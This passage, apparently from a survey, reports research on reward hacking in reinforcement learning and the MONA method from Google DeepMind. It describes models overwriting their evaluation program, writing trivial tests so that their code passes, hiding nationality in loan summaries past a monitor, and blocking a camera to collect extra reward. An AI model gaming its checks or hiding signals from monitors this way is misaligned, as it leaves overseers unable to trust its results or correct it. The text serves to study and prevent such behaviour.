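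The share of false passes stayed flat during training, which suggests that the model was not learning to exploit the tests. In the largest error category, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick to reinforce. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short training runs.

Zhang could also predict which tasks would produce false passes. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Across tasks, this count correlated at 0.80 with the number of false passes the model later earned. Such a check can find gaps in the tests that already let the starting model's wrong solutions pass, but not gaps that the model only later learns to exploit.

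### Models that exploit their tests

A model that can edit files may be able to change the test itself. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Wu and Tang in which models could overwrite the program that evaluated them. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving only 1.2% of the problems. Its early attempts to cheat failed and it backed off, but it later tried again and succeeded. This happened most readily when rewards for honest work were scarce, as we would expect from comparing those rewards with the rewards for cheating.

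Models can also learn to cheat from examples. Khalifa and colleagues, also in the survey, first trained six models on recorded solutions, of which only 1.2% contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the recorded solutions, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their true performance levelled off.

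A model that writes its own tests can earn a high reward without solving the problem or tampering with anything. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 1.5 Flash write ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same expected output, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its training reward rose, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests.

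### The case for judging steps

Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking because neither action would have earned the full reward without the other. Writing trivial tests helps the model only because its later code can pass them more easily. Developers usually deal with such exploits by changing the reward once they notice them. The researchers expect this to stop working as AI systems learn strategies that people can't understand well enough to judge.

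Their alternative, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), trains the agent to choose the action with the highest

immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only those whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer in advance. Later rewards do not affect the training of earlier actions.

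Suppose trivial and thorough tests both score 1 for correctness, and the model's code then passes all of the trivial tests but only half of the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the test-writing step a return of 2 for trivial tests and 1.5 for thorough ones. Under MONA, the return is 1 either way, so the model has no incentive to make its tests easier, even if the overseer wouldn't notice that they were trivial.

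The formula is much like HuRL at λ = 0, where a heuristic replaces all future rewards, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the similarity. The resulting bias is an unwanted side effect of faster learning in HuRL, but it is deliberate in MONA because it keeps the agent from learning strategies the overseer wouldn't have approved.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both:

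- **Writing tests and code.** Over ten runs, MONA earned a lower training reward than ordinary training but did better on the separate tests.
- **Reviewing loans.** The model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers made nationality a perfect predictor of the right decision. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, and the monitor didn't catch it. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality made no difference to the model's performance.
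- **Pushing a box into a hole.** A camera ends the episode once it sees a box go in. An agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the project's released data that ordinary training led to this exploit 91.5% of the time. MONA never did, and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When the researchers scored each loan summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision, the summaries again revealed nationality. Step labels therefore can't come from sampled continuations, as they do in many process reward models, and the approval has to depend mostly on the overseer's foresight.

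### What step-level approval costs

An overseer can't approve of a good plan without seeing why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a mistake, and MONA would probably not have found it.

Errors in the approval can add up, as they do in a dense proxy. If success is worth 1 and the overseer misjudges the future value of each action by at most 0.01, the worst-case loss in a 50-step task is 1, the entire reward.

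Heath replaced the ideal approval in the box task with approval from a trained model. The best version never blocked the camera but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the low success rate may mostly be due to too little training.

Letting the agent optimise over several steps could be a compromise. In the box task, this generally improved performance when the approval was noisy, but with a long enough horizon the agent used the camera trick again. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think developers should try better monitoring first. If developers can still find and fix multi-step exploits one at a time, MONA may not be worth the loss in performance.

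Agents can also exploit step judgements. In the coding task, a model could use a single step to write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. An agent can also learn to make an action sound better than it is, much as language models learn to exploit process reward models. Shorter steps are easier to judge, but they leave more of the planning to the overseer.

MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step exploits, but a model may still carry them out for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues cite an objection from Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that a model trained on short-term rewards could still learn to pursue longer-term goals of its own.
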